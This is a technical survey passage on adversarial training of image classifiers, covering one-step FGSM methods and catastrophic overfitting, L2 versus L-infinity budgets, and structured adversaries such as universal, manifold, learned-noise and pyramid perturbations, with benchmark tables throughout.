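In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived one-step training by starting FGSM at a random point in the ball. They recommended a step of 1.25ε, followed by projection back into the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

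Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that removing the variety from 10-step PGD perturbations did not make training on them less effective. They moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the cube, where every coordinate changes by exactly ε. Training on these corners gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. This counts against Wong and colleagues' explanation that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied.

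Their own explanation is that random starts make the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α, they show that its root-mean-square Euclidean length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With α = 1.25ε, this is about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the random start therefore shortens the perturbation about as much as cutting the FGSM step to 7/255 would. They tested the shorter step without randomness, stopping each training run before any collapse. It gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

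So a deliberately weaker attack produced a model that was 9 points more robust. The error in FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so the shorter step was closer to the worst perturbation of its own length. At larger budgets, however, the network needs training on perturbations that a one-step attack can't find. At ε = 16/255, training with random-start FGSM gave 22.24% robust accuracy even when it stopped before the collapse, while training with 10-step PGD gave 30.65%.

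### Ways to prevent the collapse

If lost linearity causes the collapse, one remedy is to penalise nonlinearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

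Adding noise to the training images takes less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared it with three other ways of altering the images, such as cutting out patches or blending two images, and found that only noise made the loss more linear. Other remedies adapt the step size to each image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the training images by gradient size and lengthened the step. Training collapsed first on the images with the largest gradients, which suggests giving those images shorter steps.

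*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates, and adjusts the norm that defines the attack step according to how concentrated they are. Training took 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. With added noise and a loss term that encourages consistent predictions, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But replacing FGSM with another one-step attack does not in itself prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it also occurred when training with one iteration of DeepFool at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, though not at 6/255.

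SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates how far a single step should go. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and H the Hessian. In the L2 version, a perturbation of αg changes the loss by approximately

α‖g‖₂² + ½α² gᵀHg.

If the loss curves downwards along g, this is largest at α* = −‖g‖₂² / (gᵀHg). Computing H would be expensive, but training already requires a backward pass at the perturbed image, and extending it to the input gives the gradient g′ there. Since g′ ≈ g + αHg, it follows that

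α* ≈ α / (1 − g · g′ / ‖g‖₂²).

If g · g′ is 0.6‖g‖₂², the peak is 2.5 times the current step length away. If it is −‖g‖₂², the step was twice as long as it should have been. In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a small constant, caps the result, and uses a running average from earlier batches. This adds negligible computation.

The cosine between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

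Fixes that work on CIFAR-10 often fail on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. N-FGSM uses more starting noise and omits the projection back into the ball, while AAER penalises perturbations that lower the loss. Models trained with either method had less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 35.5% for SORA. GradAlign, tried with five settings, reached at most 8.7% under 10-step PGD. If finding a setting that works takes several training runs, a one-step method loses much of the compute it saves.

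### Whether L2 training collapses less often

One-step L2 training can collapse too. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) added label-revealing features to CIFAR-10 images, then trained against a single normalised gradient step. With an L2 budget of 1.5, the network collapsed once the added features were strong enough, but with a budget of 1 it didn't collapse at any of the same strengths.

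Both budgets are much larger than the customary 0.5. They can be compared with L-infinity budgets by length, since a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by ε has a Euclidean length of about 55.4ε. FGSM training worked up to 6/255, a length of 1.30, and collapsed at 8/255, a length of 1.74. In the L2 experiment, collapse appeared between budgets close to these lengths, although the added features make that experiment a harsher test than ordinary data. An L2 budget of 0.5 is as long as an L-infinity perturbation of only 2.3/255, and at that size FGSM and 10-step PGD gave almost equally robust models.

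The same conversion suggests that ordinary ImageNet training is safe from collapse. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, so an L-infinity perturbation that changes each value by 2/255 has an L2 length of about 3. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255.

The shape of the ball seems to matter less than its size. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed and the same curvature bound applies in every direction, the largest possible error of the linear approximation, as a share of the gain it predicts, is about 4.4 times smaller for an L2 step of 0.5 than for an L-infinity step of 8/255. If the two steps had the same L2 length, it would be only 20% smaller for the L2 step.

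The L2 advantage would be larger for gradients concentrated in a few coordinates, because a sign step moves equally far along every coordinate, including those that hardly affect the loss. If such gradients cause collapse, this is a second reason to expect fewer collapses in L2 training.

The outer problem, minimizing the loss over the weights, is also smoother under an L2 limit than under an L-infinity limit. Kanai and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier whose weights stay away from zero, the gradient of the worst-case L2 loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Under an L-infinity limit, the gradient can jump when a weight changes sign. They extended the L2 result to general models near a well-behaved maximum, but did not study catastrophic overfitting.

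Teymourian and colleagues tried the L2 version of SORA on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5. It gave 81.94% clean accuracy and 53.72% accuracy under 10-step PGD, so training did not collapse. But they report no results for plain one-step L2 training, which might not have collapsed either. The robust accuracy is also low. Every L2 model in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests kept at least 66% accuracy under the much stronger AutoAttack at the same budget. Those models weren't matched to SORA's in architecture or training, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy one-step training loses, but SORA's result is still no evidence that a single L2 step is good enough.

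### How many steps are worth paying for

If a forward pass and a backward pass together count as one pass, training takes 2 passes per batch with one attack step, 4 with three and 11 with ten. Going from ten steps to three therefore cuts computation by almost two-thirds.

Three long L2 steps should usually be enough when the contraction condition holds by a wide margin. Near the optimum, with κ = 0.1 and steps of 2ε, they remove more than 99% of the shortfall in loss.

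Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of training with 1, 2 and 10 L-infinity steps is consistent with this. The number of steps hardly affected robustness on CIFAR-10 with budgets up to 6/255, or on photographs of house numbers with budgets up to 4/255. Two-step training also collapsed, but only at larger budgets than FGSM training did.

In a wider comparison, *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, using the same schedule and no extra data. The methods are built on sign steps, so the results concern L-infinity training. All the methods below except PGD use one-step attacks. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

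| Training method | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 52.87 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| GAT | 85.10 | 53.81 | 49.15 | 2,876 |
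| SSAT | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 | 2,121 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

The best one-step methods came within half a point of the best PGD model's accuracy under AutoAttack, in about 40% of the training time. LIET keeps label information out of the attack's starting point, while NuAT and GAT penalise predictions that change too much near an image. Yao and Pan also helped to develop LIET. Averaging the weights over the course of PGD training raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points, far more than the gap between the best one-step methods and PGD.

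Training against a weaker attack doesn't automatically preserve accuracy on unperturbed images, because the penalties and noise that keep one-step training stable can also reduce it. On CIFAR-100, LIET's accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.3 points of the best PGD model's, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 7.2 points lower.

The benchmark understates how unstable one-step training is. Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, so a model that collapsed late in training could still be scored on a version saved before the collapse. That probably explains why plain FGSM training scored 37% robust accuracy instead of zero.

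Even this selection missed one apparent failure. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. Those figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 10-step PGD, it averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so the failed run would have looked almost as robust as the others. A model trained on a weak attack therefore needs to be tested against something stronger than a short PGD run.

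### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), weakens the attack by stopping it early. It runs PGD only until the model misclassifies the image, optionally takes a few more steps, and trains on the result. The idea is that the worst perturbation may move the image far into another class's region, and that forcing the network to fit it can worsen predictions on ordinary images.

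The attacks get harder as the model improves. Training on a perturbation that only just causes an error moves the decision boundary slightly further from the image, so the next attack on that image needs a larger perturbation. Once the model correctly classifies every perturbed image the attack produces, the attack uses all its steps.

Stopping early also saves computation on images that are easy to attack. If half the images in a batch were misclassified after 3 steps, the typical number in Doldo and colleagues' L-infinity tests, and the rest needed all 10, the average would be 6.5 steps per image.

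The SSAT results in Pan and Yao's table are a reason for caution about this approach. SSAT, a one-step relative of friendly training, tries several lengths along the FGSM direction and uses the shortest that fools the model. Compared with the best PGD model, it gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 2.7 points under 50-step PGD and 12.2 points under AutoAttack. PGD missed most of the adversarial examples that remained. SSAT uses a single gradient, so friendly training with several steps may do better, but a PGD test alone couldn't establish that.

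Shortening the step alone leads to a similar tradeoff. Teymourian and colleagues halved the step in N-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and kept the starting noise the same. Clean accuracy rose from 79.1% to 86.6%, while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 48.7% to 39.8%. On CIFAR-100, SSAT gained 9.2 points of clean accuracy over the best PGD model and lost 8.1 under AutoAttack. These L-infinity results suggest that, once the training attack is weak enough to make a real difference, robustness falls by about one point for each point of clean accuracy gained.

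The closest L2 evidence comes from Rony and colleagues, who trained on the short perturbations that DDN finds. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, their model was 1 to 3 points less accurate than the PGD-trained models of Rice and Engstrom. The three models differ in other ways too, so the effect of training on shorter perturbations could be smaller or larger.

### When training needs a strong attack

A weak attack does less harm early in training than late. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an average gradient cosine of 0.85 in a ResNet-18 before training, and they prove that it can't be below 0.5 for a very wide one-layer network with random weights. The loss is therefore close enough to linear at the start for one step to be a good attack. Training can later destroy this linearity, so the same attack may become a bad one.

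Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the paper's analysis suggests that the inner problem needs to be solved more accurately towards the end of training, so its method starts with FGSM and switches to PGD. If the first 70% of training used one step and the rest used ten, the average would be 4.7 passes per batch instead of 11. The reduction is smaller if the switch has to come sooner, and in the worst case the schedule takes as much compute as using PGD throughout.

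Starting with a weaker attack may also help small networks to learn at all. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD from the beginning ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn an accurate classifier from unperturbed images. The researchers didn't test whether starting with a weaker attack would have prevented this.

The switch need not be scheduled in advance. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, monitor accuracy under PGD and change to PGD training when that accuracy drops. Teymourian and colleagues point out that the cosine between the two gradients could replace these compute-intensive checks, since it falls earlier and requires almost no computation.

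For L2 training at a budget of 0.5, two or three long steps with this kind of monitoring look like a better default than ten steps from the first batch. The likely loss of robustness is small, and a fall in the cosine would show when to add steps.

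## Training against structured perturbations of images

Stopping PGD early weakens the search but doesn't change the set of allowed perturbations. A structured adversary searches a different set, such as perturbations shared by all images or perturbations that resemble natural changes. Even if that set is only part of the L2 ball, training against such an adversary can make a model more robust to changes that matter in practice.

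### Why the weaker adversary can win

Let B be the L2 ball and S any subset of it. For any weights θ,

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in B of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Because S is a subset of B, a model that resists every perturbation in B also resists every perturbation in S, but a model that resists S may not resist the rest of B. For a defender who cares only about B, the only reasons to train against S are that it may take less computation and that the inner maximum over S may be easier to find.

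But the inequality compares two attacks on one fixed model. It doesn't compare the models that result from training against each attack, and it doesn't cover perturbations outside B.

Suppose two classes have their typical examples at (4, 3) and (−4, −3), and a linear classifier with weights w of length 1 separates them. Its margin, the distance from a typical example to the decision boundary, is 4w₁ + 3w₂. Training picks the w with the largest worst-case margin under perturbations of L2 norm at most ε = 1.75. An attacker who can perturb in any direction lowers the margin by 1.75 for any w, so the best choice is w = (0.8, 0.6). An attacker who can change only the first coordinate lowers it by 1.75w₁, so the best choice becomes w = (0.6, 0.8).

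Now suppose the real threat is a change in lighting that can shift the first coordinate by 7. The table gives each classifier's margin, and a negative margin means an error.

| Test | Trained against the whole ball | Trained against the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Worst perturbation of length 1.75 | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| First coordinate shifted by 1.75 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
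| First coordinate shifted by 7 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

Training against the weaker adversary produces the classifier that is still correct after the lighting change, though it does slightly worse inside the ball. A stronger L2 adversary would not have helped, because it subtracts the same ε from every classifier's margin and leaves the best w unchanged. The advantage depends on correctly guessing the kind of perturbation. If the shift of 7 had been in the second coordinate, the classifier trained against the whole ball would have had a margin of 0.80 and the other a margin of −0.80.

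### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker maximises the average loss

(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

over one δ, which can't exceed the average of N separate maxima. The gap can be very large. If a linear classifier has two equally common classes and a linear loss, any shared δ helps one class exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the average loss doesn't change at all. With one perturbation per class, the attacker gets the full per-image maximum back. This may be why, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), training with class-wise perturbations greatly improved robustness to universal attacks.

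*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of training fast. The method keeps one δ throughout training and improves it with a single sign step per batch, so there is no inner loop. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, compared with about eight times as much for training against 7-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The PGD figures in the first two rows come from Mądry and colleagues' tests.

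| Training | No attack | Universal attack | 20-step PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam steps | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

Training against the universal adversary gave the best accuracy under universal attacks because the resulting models were more accurate than the PGD-trained model to begin with. The universal attack lowered their accuracy by 1.7 and 2.7 points, more than the 1.2 points the PGD-trained model lost. Against an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image, the universally trained models lose most of their apparent robustness.

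*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) also found that ordinary adversarial training defends surprisingly well against universal perturbations but reduces clean accuracy more than necessary. It proposes training instead on a tight upper bound on the universal loss, obtained by having each small group of images share a perturbation. This is an upper bound because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each group can do at least as well as one who must use the same perturbation for all the images.

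The perturbation has to keep changing during training. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack*, training on a fixed perturbation computed in advance helps only marginally.

Universal training is most useful where per-image training is infeasible. Shafahi and colleagues trained on ImageNet at an L-infinity budget of 10/255, for which they knew of no model that could resist per-image attacks. Their AlexNet had 42.0% accuracy under a universal attack, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. The training lowered accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. A version of the training that reuses the backward pass of the weight update, and so adds almost no computation, gave only 28.3% accuracy under attack.

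The benefit hardly extended to other threats. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested a universally trained AlexNet on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and snow. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.2% overall, but fell from 23.9% to 23.1% on the corruptions other than noise.

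### Perturbations that stay among realistic images

PGD's perturbations usually look like noise, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) offer a geometric explanation in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assume that realistic images of a class lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A well-trained classifier's loss is near zero everywhere on that surface, so the loss barely changes along the surface and its gradient is nearly perpendicular to it. On a synthetic set of letters whose manifold is known exactly, the realistic image nearest to a PGD adversarial example was almost always the original.

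Training on such examples therefore forces a network to learn about images that never occur naturally. Stutz and colleagues instead search along the manifold. A decoder, written dec, turns a short code z into an image, and the attacker solves

maximise L(dec(z + ζ), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

The limit applies to the code, so the perturbed image can lie inside or outside a given L2 ball. The attack might thicken a letter's strokes or remove the tail of a handwritten 8.

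Training against this adversary lowered the error on unperturbed test images. The improvement was largest on the synthetic letters with few training images, and it shrank as the manifold became harder to model. It was still significant on handwritten digits but mostly disappeared on pictures of clothing, for which the decoder was a less accurate generative model. Training against an adversary that could only shift, shear, scale and rotate the image restored the improvement, and worked better than training on random transformations of the same kind.

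The decoder also has to preserve the label. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. When they used one model for all classes, the attack too often turned an image into a genuine example of another class, and training against it stopped helping.

None of this produced robustness in the original ball. PGD's success rate stayed about the same however low the test error was, except in networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues mainly used an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but they found the same pattern with L2 attacks at a budget of 1.5. (Their printed formula for the L2 projection has a maximum where it should have a minimum, which is probably a misprint.) Ordinary adversarial training gave robustness, but needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to reach the same clean accuracy on the synthetic letters. Mixing the two kinds of training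 gave results in between.

### Learned noise and small L2 balls

Structure also lets an adversary make much larger changes without destroying the picture. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate the noise that most confuses a classifier. The generator must treat every pixel independently and in the same way, and produce noise of a fixed L2 length. The classifier's average loss on this noise can't exceed its maximum loss over an L2 ball of that radius, so the generator is a weak adversary for its budget.

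But the L2 budget can be far larger than the 3 customary for ImageNet attacks. Gaussian noise needs an L2 length of 39 to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on half of the ImageNet test images, and the learned noise needs about 16. An unrestricted attacker with a budget of 39 could paint a different object into many photographs, so it would make no sense to train against every perturbation within that budget.

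Rusak and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator together. Half of each batch was clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier versions of it. The next table compares the result with training on Gaussian noise and with an existing L-infinity adversarially trained model. All four models are ResNet-50 networks, and the attack columns show accuracy under PGD and DDN.

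| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | L2 attack, ε = 0.12 | L-infinity attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Most of the gain comes from adding noise rather than from choosing it adversarially. On corruptions other than noise, training with the learned noise beat training with plain Gaussian noise by only 0.6 points. Without samples from earlier generators, the learned noise did slightly worse than Gaussian noise.

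The L2 column shows some extra robustness within the L2 ball, but at a budget 25 times smaller than usual. Even at that budget, the model trained with learned noise lost 26 points under attack, compared with 2 points for the adversarially trained model.

The poor ImageNet-C results in the last row suggest that ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) attributes this to the size of the perturbation budget. Earlier comparisons had used published models trained with large budgets to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, L-infinity training gave 73.8% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255, compared with 74.5% for non-adversarial training.

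They then tuned the budget separately for each norm and dataset.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Plain L2 training was the best of the three on corrupted images, and it needed only one gradient step per batch. The study's closer examination of the CIFAR-10 model uses an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual value. Extra PGD steps would do little to strengthen the attack in a ball that small.

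It is surprising that such a small ball helps, because most corruptions move an image much further than 0.1. To explain this, Kireev and colleagues compare L2 adversarial training with training on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost always has an L2 length close to 2.8. A network trained only on noisy images had a lower loss near that noise level than on weaker or stronger noise. An L2 adversary can use any point in the ball, so the network can't specialise in one length.

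Adding Gaussian noise to only half of the training images fixed the specialisation and gave 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, 1.6 points more than L2 adversarial training. That average includes noise corruptions, which favours training on noise. L2 training was the only method that improved accuracy on all four types of corruption, though every method reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

L2 training helps much less on larger photographs. It raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images by 0.9 points, while Rusak and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 4.8 points, even with the noise corruptions excluded. The two studies used different classes and networks, but the gap is large enough to make noise the better first choice for larger photographs.

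### AdvProp and the best strength of attack

Adversarial examples can also improve accuracy on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvProp, which trains on each clean batch together with an adversarial copy. Xie and colleagues argue that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so they give the adversarial copy its own batch normalisation layers, which they remove after training. The clean and adversarial batches share the rest of the network's weights.

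They tested how strong the attack should be, using L-infinity PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The smaller balls are subsets of the larger ones, so this directly tests the subset argument. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for four EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7.

| Budget and steps | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
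| 1/255, 1 step | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 2/255, 3 steps | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 3/255, 4 steps | 77.3% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| 4/255, 5 steps | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

The weakest attack helps B0 and the strongest harms it. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. They also conclude that large networks do better with strong attacks, but the 0.2-point difference for B7 could easily be due to chance. The number of steps grows with the budget, so the table can't show which of the two matters.

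Search quality seems unimportant for this purpose. Starting PGD from the unperturbed image or leaving out the projection changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the three networks tested.

AdvProp helped more on other threats. For B7, it lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a score relative to a reference network, from 59.4 to 52.9. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, from 37.7% to 44.7%. Mixing clean and adversarial images without separate normalisation gave a corruption error of 56.0 and an accuracy of 40.4%. Xie and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so AdvProp's robustness in the L-infinity ball is unknown.

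Separate normalisation may not be necessary for robustness to corruptions, since Kireev and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with a well-chosen budget performed similarly. It matters more for accuracy on clean images, at least for some architectures. When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on an ordinary mixture of clean and adversarial images, its clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

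With a 5-step attack, AdvProp needs about seven passes per batch instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tested AdvProp with the same total computation as ordinary training, which allowed only 15 epochs. AdvProp's accuracy fell to 66.8%, so a fair comparison of training methods has to fix the computation as well as the number of epochs.

### Coarse and fine changes together

Pyramid adversarial training gives the attacker large changes that are coarse and small changes that are detailed. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, build each perturbation from three layers:

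δ = 20·δ₃₂ + 10·δ₁₆ + δ₁.

The first layer has one value per colour for each 32 × 32 square of the image, the second has one for each 16 × 16 square, and the third has one for every pixel. The attacker can set each value anywhere between −6/255 and 6/255.

This adversary is stronger than the one that Herrmann and colleagues compare it with, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 4/255. The fine layer alone can produce every perturbation available to that attacker. With all three layers, the adversary can change a pixel by up to 186/255, and the perturbation's L2 length can reach about 280 before clipping, compared with 6 for the L-infinity attacker. The layered structure restricts the adversary only relative to an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 186/255, who could erase the object.

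Herrmann and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on clean images and adversarial copies from a 5-step attack.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 79.92% | 17.48% | 52.46 | 29.08% |
| Random pyramid | 80.06% | 19.15% | 52.49 | 30.30% |
| Pixel adversary | 80.42% | 19.15% | 47.68 | 34.40% |
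| Pyramid adversary | 81.71% | 22.99% | 44.99 | 36.77% |

Nearly all the gain here comes from choosing the perturbation adversarially, unlike with learned noise. Giving the pixel adversary a larger budget did not close the gap, because accuracy fell once its perturbations became too large. The 16 × 16 layer alone gave 81.20% accuracy on clean images but a corruption error of 50.30, so the fine layer contributes mainly to robustness.

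The result also depends on whether training uses dropout, which randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting, for the adversarial copy. Earlier methods usually left it out. When Herrmann and colleagues did the same, clean accuracy fell to 79.43% and the corruption error rose to 54.70, both worse than with no adversarial examples. But accuracy on sketches rose to 40.25%, so which version is better depends on the threat.

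The pyramid was less consistently better on other architectures. It raised the clean accuracy of MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, from 78.27% to 79.29%, while the pixel adversary lowered it to 77.17%. On a transformer that represents images with discrete symbols, the pixel adversary did better than the pyramid on four of the eight other test sets. Herrmann and colleagues set adversarial robustness aside, so these gains are only in clean accuracy and robustness to natural or synthetic changes in the images.

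*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) combines the pyramid with a universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to all images. The method reuses the gradients from the weight update to improve the pattern. Training took 26.6 hours, compared with 36.5 for a one-step attack on each image. Clean accuracy rose by up to 1.97 points with the shared pattern and by 0.62 with the per-image attack. In a second set of runs, from a stronger baseline of about 79.8%, the shared pattern added at most 0.44 points, probably because its benefit overlaps with that of whatever made the baseline stronger.

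### Frequency-domain PGD

An image can also be written as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. In *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on the strengths of those waves instead of the pixels. The next table shows the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as the number of steps increases.

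| Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 2/255 | 79.95% | 72.37% | 55.53% | 47.31% | 45.88% |
| PGD, step 8/255 | 62.71% | 51.78% | 46.63% | 46.11% | 45.94% |
| Frequency-domain PGD | 56.77% | 50.16% | 46.49% | 45.96% | 45.67% |

The frequency version starts well ahead, but after 20 steps the three attacks are within 0.3 points of each other. Wang and colleagues also proved that frequencies have nothing to do with its early lead. Let A be the matrix that turns wave strengths z into pixels x = Az. The gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A step of size α therefore changes the pixels by

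A(αAᵀg) = αAAᵀg = αg,

because A is orthogonal, which means that AAᵀ is the identity. The attack is simply PGD without the sign function. With a very large step, pixels with large gradients go to their limits, while pixels with tiny gradients move only part of the way. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this works better because a tiny gradient is likely to change sign during the step.

The change of coordinates does not affect L2 attacks. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, so the L2 ball, the normalised step and the projection are the same in both coordinate systems. An adversary would have to use only some of the frequencies to be structured in the sense of the subset argument.

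Training with the new step rule initially appeared better than training with PGD, but the comparisons were unequal. With five training steps, the new rule produced a model that kept 49.1% accuracy under 20 steps of the new attack, compared with 44.7% for PGD training. However, the PGD training used steps of 2/255, and PGD with that step size was by far the weakest attack in the table after five steps. The MNIST comparison was even less equal, because 20 PGD steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.2 from its starting point, while the budget was 0.3. With 40 steps, the two training methods' accuracies under PGD were within 0.6 points of each other.

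The PGD-trained model also appeared more robust than the model trained with the new rule when tested with PGD, but not when tested with the new attack. At a budget of 16/255, twice the training budget, the model trained with ten PGD steps kept 28.9% accuracy under PGD, and the other kept 18.4%. Under the new attack, both kept about 15%.

### Several norms and perceptual distances

A defender who doesn't know which norm an attacker will use can train against several at once. This makes the training adversary stronger, because the maximum loss over the union of several balls is the largest of their separate maxima. Training this way also requires a separate search for each norm.

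A linear classifier shows why the norms can conflict. With weights w, an attacker with budget ε can lower the score by ε times the following quantity:

- **L1 attack:** the largest |wᵢ|
- **L2 attack:** ‖w‖₂
- **L-infinity attack:** the sum of all |wᵢ|

A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel and one that puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels both have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so an L2 attacker does equal damage to them. An L-infinity attacker does ten times as much damage to the second, and an L1 attacker does ten times as much to the first. L2 training therefore favors neither classifier, while training against L-infinity or L1 attacks makes the model more vulnerable to the other.

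Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple classification task, robustness to L-infinity perturbations conflicts with robustness to L1 perturbations and with robustness to rotations and shifts. Testing with L2 PGD alone can miss this loss of robustness, as it did for one MNIST network they trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 perturbations.

Perceptual training replaces the norm with an estimate of how different two images look. The usual measure, LPIPS, passes both images through a trained network and compares their activations. According to Kireev and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues introduced an approximate version of this training in 2021 to make models resist types of perturbation not seen in training. Searching within an LPIPS limit is slow because there is no simple formula for projecting back onto the allowed set. Kireev and colleagues instead perturb each layer's activations directly,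 much as latent adversarial training does. They report that this is much faster than the earlier method and at least as effective, and that it works better on corruptions than plain L2 or L-infinity training.

### Attacks and corruptions not seen in training

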